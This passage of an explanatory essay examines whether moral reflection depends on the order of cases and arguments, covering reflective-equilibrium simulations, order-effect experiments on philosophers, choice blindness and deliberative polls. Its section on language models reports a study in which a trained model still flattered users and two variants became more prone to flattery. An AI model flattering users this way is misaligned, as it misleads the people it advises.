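Freivogel generated 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences, their negations, and five to eight valid arguments with one or two premises. For every topic he drew two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 starting points in total. He used the weights from the trolley example, which he had chosen because a search showed they often led to full equilibria. When options tied, the program followed every branch, so he could see all the endpoints a person might reach.

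Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 per cent) led to exactly one. A simulated person who reached full equilibrium would therefore usually reach the same one each time, but almost a quarter of these starting points led to several.

That figure may be too low or too high as a guide to anything else, and it is hard to say which. The simulated person considers all the sentences at once, so the order in which she meets arguments cannot sway her. Freivogel notes that ties are the only source of path dependence in the model, and he expects realistic topics to produce more of them. Tanja Rechnitzer's detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements, which would allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) different sets of commitments.

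On the other hand, exact ties are common partly because the scoring counts every commitment the same, however firmly a person holds it. The model therefore could not distinguish Giovanni from his sister. If the program recorded degrees of confidence, many ties would disappear. But then a tiny difference in confidence would decide which principle a person adopted, and her endpoint would depend on her exact starting point instead of on chance.

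Freivogel then compared the two people assigned to each topic. In 2,444 pairs, both people had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) it was the same one. This is a respectable result, given that their starting commitments were random. But the test favoured agreement, because the two people in each pair accepted the same arguments and used the same weights. People who disagree about ethics often disagree about which arguments are valid and how much simplicity matters.

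Requiring two people to hold identical views is a strict standard, so he also looked for weaker kinds of agreement. Following Tersman, he counted two sets of views as compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. He compared 7,368 pairs of endpoints with the starting commitments that had led to them. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end, and reflection made 27 per cent of the initially incompatible pairs compatible. He also measured how similar the two people's views were, sentence by sentence, and found that similarity usually rose slightly.

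Reflection sometimes created disagreement as well. Of the pairs that began with compatible views, 17 per cent ended with incompatible ones. Freivogel traces this to cases where the only theories that could accommodate both people's commitments were untidy. Each person preferred a neater theory that contradicted the other's, then adjusted their judgments to fit it. Two friends who had never disagreed about a particular case could come to disagree about it in this way after each had worked out a simple theory of justice.

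He thinks the same preference for neat theories also explains most of the agreement. Few theories combine a small number of principles with a large content, so people who look for them have fewer places to end up. In additional simulations, compatible endpoints were rarer when he gave systematicity a low weight and more common when he gave it a high one, which supports this explanation. He thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have often overlooked this part of the method. But someone who expects morality to consist of many independent duties would see no reason to give simplicity so much weight, and could reasonably attribute the resulting agreement to the scoring.

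### Few endpoints, but every answer among them

Some critics have made the more extreme charge that reflective equilibrium could justify virtually anything. To test this, Freivogel ran the model on 30 random topics, using all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In the median topic, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different endpoints. Most sets of views cannot survive the process, so not everyone can keep their initial beliefs with only minor changes.

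Part of that reduction follows from the definitions. In full equilibrium, a person's commitments must be exactly what her theory implies, and theories with a single principle get the highest possible score for systematicity. With seven sentences and their negations, there are only fourteen such theories. A model that strongly favours theories with one or two principles will therefore have few endpoints.

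The results for individual sentences are less comforting. In all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint, and so did its negation. If one of the sentences had been "it is permissible to eat animals", some people would have been in full equilibrium while accepting it and others while rejecting it. Different starting points were almost always responsible for this. Only 8 of the 30,879 individual starting points led to endpoints that together included every sentence and its negation.

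Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is pluralist, meaning that it can justify more than one set of views but not all of them. He recommends reporting an equilibrium together with the starting commitments, arguments and weights that produced it. Given one such combination, a person can hardly ever justify every answer. If people with different combinations discover that they have reached drastically different views, he thinks they should doubt whether they are in equilibrium and keep reflecting, as Scanlon and Tersman recommend.

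This is a reasonable answer to the charge that anything goes. But for someone who wants to know what to value, the number of possible complete sets of views matters less than whether they agree on the question at hand. The model does not show that they agree on any question. The suggestion that people would revise their views after comparing them may well be right, but the simulations cannot support it because the simulated people never meet.

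Freivogel also leaves out the nearly half of the 26,000 starting points that did not lead to a full equilibrium. He argues that a flawed result is no objection to a method if the person using it could still have improved the result. That is fair when the question is whether reflective equilibrium justifies beliefs. But a prediction of where a long reflection would end has to include those starting points too, because reflection from them also stops somewhere.

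Above all, the sentences in these simulations have no meaning. They are variables connected by random arguments, and the starting commitments are random too. Freivogel adds in his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), that the framework cannot represent inductive or probabilistic reasoning, or the internal structure of a sentence. Real moral views come from people with a common biology and overlapping upbringings, which probably makes them easier to reconcile than random ones. But real topics are also much larger, and people dispute the arguments themselves. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so 27 per cent is not an estimate of how often two people would converge.

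### Cases that arrive one at a time

People seldom consider a whole topic at once. A philosopher might settle on a principle after thinking about a runaway trolley, before considering the case of a man on a bridge. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated this kind of reflection in groups of ten people who each worked alone.

Each person sorts the same cases into those she accepts and those she rejects. A case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as YYYN. Her rule has a *center*, which is a typical case, and a *tolerance*, which is the largest share of answers on which another case may differ from the center and still fall under the rule. Some cases also come with an intuition that she should accept or reject them. If she has no intuition, or if it agrees with her rule, she follows the rule. If the two clash, she has four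 options:

- She can move the center of her rule so that it gives the intuitive verdict.
- She can make the rule more or less tolerant.
- She can suppress the intuition and follow the rule.
- She can postpone the case. When she comes back to it, she no longer has the intuition and follows the rule.

Most simulated people used one of these responses at least 90 per cent of the time, while some chose among them at random. Nobody could reverse an earlier verdict. Under these restrictions, everyone is certain to reach an equilibrium in which her rule fits all her verdicts, so any remaining disagreement is between people who have finished reflecting.

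To see how they can differ, suppose the question is whether someone must help a child, and the four letters answer these questions. Is the child nearby? Is the child's life in danger? Would helping take little sacrifice? Is this person the only one who can help? A woman's center is YYYN, which represents a nearby child whose life is in danger and whom she can help with little sacrifice, though others could help too. Her tolerance is 0.25, so a case falls under the rule if it differs from the center in at most one answer.

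She now considers NYYY, a distant child in mortal danger whom only she can help, again cheaply. Intuitively, she must help. But the case differs from her center in two answers, so her rule does not cover it. If she decides to move the center, she can do so in two equally small ways:

- NYYN, the distant child whom others could help
- YYYY, the nearby child whom only she can help

NYYN and YYYY each differ by one answer from her old center and from the new case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter have her pick one at random, unless she regards some features as more important than others. Her choice will affect cases she has not yet thought about. In NNYN, for example, a distant child's life is not in danger and others could help just as cheaply. She must help if her center is NYYN, which differs from this case in one answer, but not if it is YYYY, which differs in three.

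The order in which she considers cases can also determine which center she chooses. If she had already accepted YYYY under her original rule, she would have to move the center to YYYY, because moving it to NYYN would leave YYYY two steps away and reverse that verdict, which isn't allowed in the model. If she had already accepted NYYN instead, she would have to move the center to NYYN. Two people with the same rule and the same intuitions could therefore disagree about NNYN because they had thought about different children first.

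### What people had to share to agree

In the simulations, each case had five features, so there were 32 cases and 128 different rules that neither accept nor reject everything. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted how many different equilibria the ten people reached, which could range from one, if everyone agreed, to ten.

When people started with different rules, the average was close to ten. The best results for these groups were worse than the worst results for groups that started with the same rule. The remaining simulations therefore gave everyone the same starting rule, to test how much of their complete initial agreement would remain after reflection.

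People agreed less when more cases came with intuitions, because each additional intuition could clash with the rule, and two people could respond to the same clash differently. People who preferred to adjust their tolerance stayed closest together, since there are only a few levels of tolerance to choose from. But some of them became stricter and stricter until their rule covered no cases at all, not even its own center.

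To keep the number of equilibria low, the people in a group had to share all of the following:

- the rule they started with
- their dispositions for dealing with clashes
- a ranking of which features of a case matter most
- the proportion of cases about which they had an intuition
- the order in which they considered the cases

Even then, a small random element in how people responded to clashes was enough to split some groups. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely ever to meet such conditions, especially since they would also need to have the same intuitions.

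In some simulations, intuitions could accept a case only if it had a particular feature, much as someone might never feel obliged to help unless helping requires little sacrifice. This pattern brought people closer together when at most one case in ten came with an intuition, but made no noticeable difference when more did. When people disagreed, their final rules more often than not failed to overlap substantially.

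Kelly and McGrath raised the possibility that people would converge if they started from justified judgments and reflected flawlessly. Baumgaertner and Lassiter take their own simulations to show that even shared starting judgments would not be enough, since the choices people make while reflecting can still lead them to different views. This is clearly right within the model, but it is less clear how far it applies to people who reflect for a long time.

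Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should do no better. This is plausible for each person separately. But the ban on reversing earlier verdicts, which guarantees that everyone finishes, may also prevent them from agreeing. The woman who moved her center to YYYY might change her mind if she later thought about several distant children, and so come to agree with someone who had started with them. Wide reflective equilibrium would allow this, but the model never lets her reverse her first verdicts.

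The finding about intuitions also needs careful interpretation, because having few intuitions preserves agreement by leaving people with less to think about. If nobody had any intuitions, all ten people would agree perfectly, but only because they would keep the rule they were given without ever reflecting. Most of the simulations also assign intuitions to cases at random, so there may be no rule that fits them all, whereas human intuitions about helping children are presumably more orderly.

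The opposite tendencies in the two sets of simulations are compatible. Freivogel's people begin with random views and share a strong preference for simple theories, so they have room to move closer together. Most of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people begin with the same rule, so reflection can only preserve or reduce their agreement. Freivogel's simulations are better suited to studying which views can survive full scrutiny, because people in them can give up anything they started with. But these people never encounter anything in an order, so the case-by-case simulations are better for studying how early verdicts constrain later ones. Neither set can test the possibility on which defenders of wide reflective equilibrium rely, that a patient person who met the cases in order, but could always go back and reconsider, would reach the same views whatever the order.

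### Shared principles and shared precedents

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls called a reflective equilibrium full when citizens with different religions and philosophies all accept the same political conception of justice after considering one another's arguments. This differs from the full equilibrium defined by the scores above. Brun and colleagues observe that Rawls did not work out how such a consensus might come about.

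Richard Lohse used a version of Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model to simulate citizens reflecting on morality and politics. His simulated citizens change one sentence at a time, since no real citizen could compare billions of possible theories. They reflect on four comprehensive moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments, and one political conception of justice. Each citizen starts with some of the everyday judgments and no view about politics. Lohse varied the logical relations between the doctrines and the political conception, and simulated 70,000 reflections.

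On average, 35 per cent of reflections ended with the citizen accepting the political conception. When all four doctrines implied it, the rate was about 75 per cent. When none was logically connected to it, no citizen accepted it. This fits Rawls's assumption that the doctrines must support a political conception and not merely tolerate it. But the result for unconnected doctrines was inevitable, because citizens who start with no political judgments have no other reason to accept a political conception. Lohse suggests adding such judgments, which might allow citizens to accept a political conception on its own merits.

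He also warns that these rates are for single reflections, while a consensus requires most or all citizens to accept the same conception. If ten citizens each had an independent 75 per cent chance of accepting it, all ten would accept it only about 6 per cent of the time. Including rival conceptions of justice, as in any real society, would presumably make agreement even harder.

Lohse's citizens, like the people in the earlier simulations, reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that conversation would make a large difference, and in a later model they let people communicate. Each person announces her verdicts to her neighbors in a network, who treat them as precedents. When someone's intuition about a case clashes with her rule, she can use others' verdicts on that case to break the tie. Brun and colleagues report that groups with denser networks were more likely to converge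 on one principle.

Courts and academic fields work partly like this, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter noted in their first paper. Judges follow earlier rulings, and a lecturer who presents a thought experiment often mentions the usual verdict. Such precedents can keep a group in agreement even when its members would have diverged on their own. They can also make the group's principle depend on who spoke first. If the first person to consider the distant child in NNYN says that one must help, undecided members may follow her, and the group's later verdicts will build on that one. If someone with the other center had spoken first, the same people might have agreed just as completely that one need not help.

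## Experiments on the order of cases and arguments

Unlike simulated people, real people remember their first attempt at reflection. Psychologists therefore randomly assign similar people to groups, give each group the same cases in a different order, and compare the groups' answers.

These experiments leave little doubt that order affects judgments about particular cases, even among professional ethicists. It is less clear whether order still affects people's general principles once they have all seen the same cases. An effect on principles would matter more for where reflection ends.

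### Trolley cases in both orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants rated moral cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Two of the cases were versions of the trolley problem: turning a runaway boxcar onto a side track (Switch) and pushing a man into its path (Push).

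Most people condemn pushing whenever they consider it, but their view of Switch is less stable. Those who have just condemned pushing often condemn turning the boxcar as well. Those who see Switch first tend to accept it, and then condemn pushing anyway. People were therefore more likely to give both cases the same rating if they saw Push first:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
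|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

Order seems to have influenced the ethicists most, but there were only 91 of them, and the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Order also influenced judgments about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree, and about harmful omissions, such as whether snatching a drowning person's life vest is worse than failing to offer them one. Both effects were about as large in philosophers as in everyone else.

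Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the trolley experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person saw Switch and one other case, either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever opens a trap door under the victim. On a scale where higher numbers are worse, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. This difference of 0.62 standard deviations moved the average from mild approval to mild disapproval. Order had smaller effects on Drop (0.31 standard deviations) and Push (0.18).

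The effect is mostly one-sided. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann et al., 2012) reports that earlier research showed order changes only judgments of acts people normally accept, and only immediately after a case in which they reject the proposed act. The small shift for Push in the 2015 study suggests that this rule has exceptions. But if it is roughly right, someone who reflects on a mixture of cases will more often become stricter about acts she would have accepted than more lenient about acts she would have condemned.

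Learning may explain part of this. Someone who rates Switch first has not yet read about the man who gets pushed, so she has less information than someone who rates it second. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish such *updating effects*, which may reflect learning, from *genuine ordering effects*, which researchers measure only after everyone has seen all the cases. Learning is a weaker explanation for philosophers, most of whom already knew trolley problems and probably learned nothing new about them from a short questionnaire. Still, only a genuine ordering effect would show path dependence, and the ratings of individual cases can't establish one because researchers collected them before everyone had seen all the cases.

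### Which principle people accepted afterwards

At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, after every participant had seen the same cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is. Philosophers often cite the doctrine to explain why one may turn the trolley but may not push the man.

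Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. The difference was larger when the order of the moral luck cases favoured the same response. When both pairs were ordered to make people judge the two cases in each pair differently, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both were ordered the other way. Among PhDs who worked on ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

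Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' judgments, and they then picked a principle that justified those judgments. The woman in Freivogel's trolley example likewise chose between the same principles based on the judgments she already had. But the order affected philosophers' views on principles about moral luck and not on those about acts and omissions, while the reverse was true for non-philosophers.

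The 2015 study did not reproduce the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing Push or Drop first, a small difference in the unexpected direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, so it excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012. Non-philosophers also differed in the unexpected direction, with 51 per cent endorsing the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 58 per cent after seeing Push or Drop first.

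Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the second questionnaire dropped the moral luck and omission cases, put questions about disasters before the questions about principles, and told half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with earlier studies of this kind saw Push without instructions to reflect, as in the original experiment. Order made almost no difference among them, but the group was too small to rule out an effect as large as the first one. The second result therefore does not refute the first, but it leaves the claim that order changes philosophers' principles resting mainly on one experiment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call their evidence on this point equivocal.

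They found clearer signs that the choice of cases matters. For instance, 32 per cent of philosophers who had read about the trap door said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. Both groups had read about some killing on the tracks and judged the same principle. But they had read different cases, so showing each group the one it had missed might have removed the difference.

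### Whether expertise or reflection helps

In the 2015 study, 77 per cent of philosophers said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they already had a stable opinion, and 20 per cent considered themselves experts. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. This is evidence against the suggestion, made by Regina Rini and others, that philosophers with settled opinions might resist order effects. The suggestion is plausible because someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years could remember her answer.

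Professors specializing in ethics gave the two trolley cases the same rating 26 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The comparison includes only 99 ethicists, so the larger effect among them could be due to chance. The results don't establish that studying ethics makes people more suggestible, but they also provide no evidence that it protects them from order effects.

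Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed their answers, and they gave the two cases the same rating less often (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the others). But the order of the cases influenced them just as much as the others.

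Participants were no better at resisting the effects of wording. In another part of the questionnaire, they chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the first question described the outcomes by how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with only 32 per cent when it described the same outcomes by how many would be saved. Participants then answered a similar question with the opposite wording, and their answers moved towards those of people who had started with that wording. Familiarity with framing effects did not reduce the effect here either.

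These results count against Knight's suggestion that someone who knew about order effects could compensate for them, but not decisively, because knowing about a bias in general is different from learning that it has just affected you. A reader asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if philosophers were told about the effect and then allowed to reconsider. He replied that he didn't know. Telling them could reduce the effect, but it could also strengthen their wish to be consistent, which he thinks helps to produce the effect.

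*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed the findings about philosophers' biases and found new ones. It also says that researchers had tested only a handful of effects on moral philosophers, and describes the question of their expertise as far from settled. Ninety-eight seconds is too short to stand in for the years of reflection that defenders of wide reflective equilibrium have in mind. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves would not expect a different order of cases in a questionnaire to change Judith Jarvis Thomson's view about whether the cases are equivalent.

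The order of cases could still have influenced the debate that Thomson helped to start. In one variant of the switch case, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Many philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley here too, but Michael Otsuka suspected that they think so because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary switch case. He showed undergraduates a bridge case and then a loop version of it before they had heard of the switch case. Most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was impermissible in both.

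A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, and the students saw a different loop case from Thomson's. When Otsuka mentioned his conjecture in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of cases in a paper and its author's final view. This doesn't test Otsuka's idea directly, because authors may not present cases in the order they first encountered them.

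### Changing a principle with one case or one exercise

Considering a single case can change how much people agree with a moral principle for at least several hours. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people online how strongly they agreed that one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives, a principle most people strongly agree with. Some participants first considered whether a doctor may kill one person and use his organs to save five patients, which almost everyone rejects. The others first read unrelated stories.

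Those who had considered the transplant agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later the difference was still 0.59. A second experiment confirmed both results. It also included people who rated the principle only after the delay and so had no earlier answer to repeat. They too agreed less with it if they had read about the transplant that morning. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the control group would have about a 67 per cent chance of agreeing more strongly than the person from the transplant group. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50 per cent.

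Only 67 of the 195 people in the first experiment returned for the second part, and about a third returned in the second experiment. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference in initial answers between those who returned and those who dropped out, which makes it less likely that dropouts explain the result.

The change looks like an ordinary step in reflective equilibrium. People noticed that a principle conflicted with a firm judgment, and they weakened the principle. But the control group never saw the transplant case, so the experiment tested whether meeting an argument matters, not when people meet it. Showing the control group the same case that evening might well have removed the difference between the groups. In the 2015 study of philosophers, everyone had seen both of their cases before answering the question about principles. This may be why that study found no order effect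 on double effect, even though a single case had such a large effect here.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, changed later judgments with an exercise instead of a counterexample. Participants reasoned from behind the *veil of ignorance*, made famous by Rawls, deciding what should happen without knowing which of the affected people they would be. In one version, they chose which of two charities for the blind should receive $200. Those behind the veil imagined a one in three chance of being an American whom the donation would help and a two in three chance of being an Indian (Marketplace, 2020).

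Participants then made a real decision without the veil. Those who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the Indian charity, which could help more people for the same money. They also made more utilitarian choices about a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and rules for self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues ruled out several alternative explanations, including that people were merely sticking to their first answer and that taking anyone else's perspective would have had the same effect.

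A utilitarian might say that the exercise improved people's judgment by making them impartial, while someone who believes in special duties to compatriots might say that it made them overlook a morally relevant fact. On either view, including the exercise in a reflection procedure would move participants in a predictable direction. The experiment does not show whether the timing matters. People who tried the veil only after forming firm views about the charities might have changed those views just as much, or they might have rejected the exercise because it gave an answer they thought was wrong.

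### Defending an opinion one never held

People may also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick on 160 people they met in a park. Participants rated their agreement with twelve moral statements about either general principles or issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The researchers then asked them to read out some of their answers and explain them.

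A slip of paper had meanwhile stuck to the back of the clipboard, reversing two of the statements but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. Participants noticed or corrected about half of the reversals. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

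The undetected reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but still missed almost a third of them when their rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more often than anyone else. Politically active people noticed more often for statements about current issues than for statements about general principles, which suggests that familiarity with a particular dispute may help.

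This experiment did not test order. Hall and colleagues also told participants about the trick before they left, so nobody knows how long the new opinions would have lasted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains. In some studies, people came to prefer the option they had wrongly been given, but those studies measured the preference only seconds after the choice.

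Choice blindness matters for models of reflection that assume people know where they started. A few minutes after writing down their commitments, some of Hall's participants could not have calculated their faithfulness score in Beisbart and colleagues' model. If a person can mistake a new opinion for an old one and then find good reasons for it, an accident early in her reflection could influence the rest without her realizing there is anything to correct. A reliable record of her earlier views would help with this problem.

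### Language models

Researchers can start a large language model from the same state as often as they like, which makes it easier to test the same model in both orders. So far, though, they have mostly studied the order of two options within one question.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse, then repeated each question with the situations swapped, because models can favour an option for its position alone. The paper leaves open whether such effects are larger in models than in people. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes bias due to an answer's position from bias due to its wording or the stance it expresses. A preference for whichever option comes first resembles a habit of ticking the top box more than it resembles the order effect in philosophers, whose judgment of one case changed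 how they judged the next.

Training can remove this kind of order effect. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that wrote arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels, judged pairs of its own arguments, and received rewards for the better ones. It became more decisive and gave the same answer whichever option came first. But it still tended to flatter users, and rephrasing a question could change its answer. Two training variants made the model equally insensitive to order but more prone to flattery. A reflection procedure could reach the same endpoint for every order of arguments simply because its participants had become stubborn, or because they agreed with whoever was asking.

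van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B about everyday conflicts of the kind posted on Reddit. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, verdicts survived superficial changes to the text but flipped when the narrator's point of view changed. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the least stable. All four models were out of date by late 2026, so the percentage may differ for newer ones. Changing the narrator is also different from changing the order of cases or arguments, and it may legitimately suggest something new about the situation. The finding is more relevant to the earlier worry about how an AI adviser words its summaries.

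None of this shows where a model would end up after long reflection. Researchers could find out by giving copies of one model the same cases and arguments in different orders, letting each copy revise its earlier verdicts, and comparing their final principles. The results would apply to that model, and extending them to people would require further evidence.

### A better test of path dependence

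A similar experiment with people would have to run for months. Participants would first state their views on some principles and cases. Each would then receive the same twenty or so cases and arguments in a random order, spread over many weeks, and could change earlier answers as often as they liked. The researchers would ask about the principles again, along with some new cases, at the end and a year later.

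If the groups differed halfway through but not at the end, the order effects in existing experiments would be temporary, as defenders of wide reflective equilibrium expect. If they still differed a year later, the order would have had a lasting effect. The researchers would need to ask each question at least twice at every stage, because some people change their answers from one week to the next for no reason. This makes their views hard to measure, but it doesn't mean the order of the arguments has led them to different endpoints.

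Averages could also hide path dependence. Encountering Singer's drowning child argument early might lead one person to accept more demanding moral principles and another to reject them. The average could then stay the same even though both people had changed their views. Sorting participants by their initial views would reveal some of these cases. To test Scanlon's advice, the researchers could show some participants how people with similar initial views had reasoned in a different order, and see whether they then came to agree.

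If the final difference were as large as the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman found for double effect in 2012, 62 against 46 per cent, an experiment comparing two orders would need about 150 people per order to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a difference half as large, it would need about 600 per order. More people than this would have to be recruited, because some would not finish. Horne and colleagues lost about two thirds of their participants in six hours, though they paid only $1.50.

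## Experiments on deliberating groups

People do most of their moral reflection with others. They argue with friends, serve on juries and respond to one another's essays, and a long reflection might involve everyone alive. As the example of Giovanni and his friends showed, agreement within a group doesn't guarantee that similar groups would agree with one another.

Suppose six people rate a policy from 0 to 10 and then discuss it in two rooms, each with one person at 2, one at 4 and one at 6. After an hour, everyone in one room is at 2 and everyone in the other is at 6. The people in each room now agree, but the variance of all six ratings has risen from about 2.7 to 4. Discussion would therefore appear to create consensus to a researcher who visited only one room, and division to one who pooled the questionnaires without noting the rooms.

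The most useful experiments have many groups discuss the same question separately, then compare the groups' final views. If researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. Any large differences at the end must then come from the discussions, or from small initial differences in membership that the discussions magnified.

### Juries and like-minded citizens

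Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 citizens. Jurors judged what a defendant should pay in punitive damages, first alone and then together. The juries' awards were systematically higher than what their median members had favoured beforehand. The researchers think this happened because arguments for high awards are more persuasive than arguments for low ones. When jurors instead used a scale to rate how severely the defendant should be punished, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

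Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman found that individual jurors' awards were erratic and that deliberation made awards even more so. Members of a jury could therefore settle on a single figure that was still far from those of other juries. If jurors had simply moved to an average of one another's figures, as in DeGroot's model, extreme figures would have partly cancelled out, and awards would have varied less between juries than between individuals. The dollar scale may partly explain the result, since it has no upper limit and gives jurors little idea of what a normal figure would be.

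In a later experiment, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 citizens of Colorado and divided them into small groups that differed politically from the start. Some groups came from Boulder, a predominantly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a predominantly conservative one. All the groups discussed global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after trying to reach a verdict as a group.

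The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, while the gap between the two cities grew. People's private answers changed too, so they were not just being polite in front of the others.

Discussion moves like-minded people further in the direction they already leaned, an effect psychologists call *group polarization*. Sunstein gives two explanations. If most people in a room favour a climate treaty, most of the arguments they mention will favour it too, and some of these will be new to some members. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their positions to fit in. Which explanation is right matters for a long reflection, because an unbalanced pool of arguments would even out once everybody had heard every argument, but the wish to fit in might last as long as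 people kept talking.

The Colorado experiment is evidence of starting-point dependence in groups, but not of path dependence, because the two cities began with different views. It doesn't show whether a group from Boulder would have reached a different conclusion if it had repeated its discussion from the same starting views.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed *deliberative polls* to find out what a representative sample of people would think about an issue if they could discuss it under good conditions. In one of these polls, America in One Room, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and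 colleagues, 2021) compared their answers with those of 844 people who answered the same questions but did not attend.

The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend event. On 26 of these, most Democrats and most Republicans began on opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party took the most extreme position. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

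The two parties sometimes moved closer together by shifting in the same direction. Republicans' average rating of a proposal to admit fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39. If the parties had only been averaging their opinions, the Democrats' rating would have risen. Something else must have influenced both parties, such as the briefing papers, the experts, or what participants said about refugees and immigrants they knew.

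Fishkin and colleagues picked the 26 proposals because the parties disagreed strongly about them, which left plenty of room for convergence. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21. But the people who stayed at home hardly changed their views on the polarized proposals, so the choice of extreme cases doesn't fully explain the convergence on them.

It is less clear how long the moderation of political attitudes lasted. PolicyEd (2022) describes it as a short-run effect and says that people ultimately went back to their old views. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, but that the deliberators' voting intentions still differed dramatically from the control group's more than a year later. If people return to their old views after going home, the views they held at the end of the weekend were not strictly the endpoint of their reflection.

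### Why the results differ

The Colorado groups moved apart and the voters in Dallas moved together, but the two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Colorado | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group | Like-minded people from one city | A random mix of voters |
| Information | Whatever members already knew | Briefings with arguments on both sides, and panels of opposing experts |
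| Moderators | None | Trained to cover both sides and hide their own views |
| Task | Reach a verdict as a group | Reach a judgment of one's own |
| Final opinions | Private | Private |

Any of these factors except privacy could explain the difference. Fishkin and colleagues argue that balanced materials and moderators correct imbalances in the pool of arguments, and that people feel less pressure to conform when the group does not have to reach a decision.

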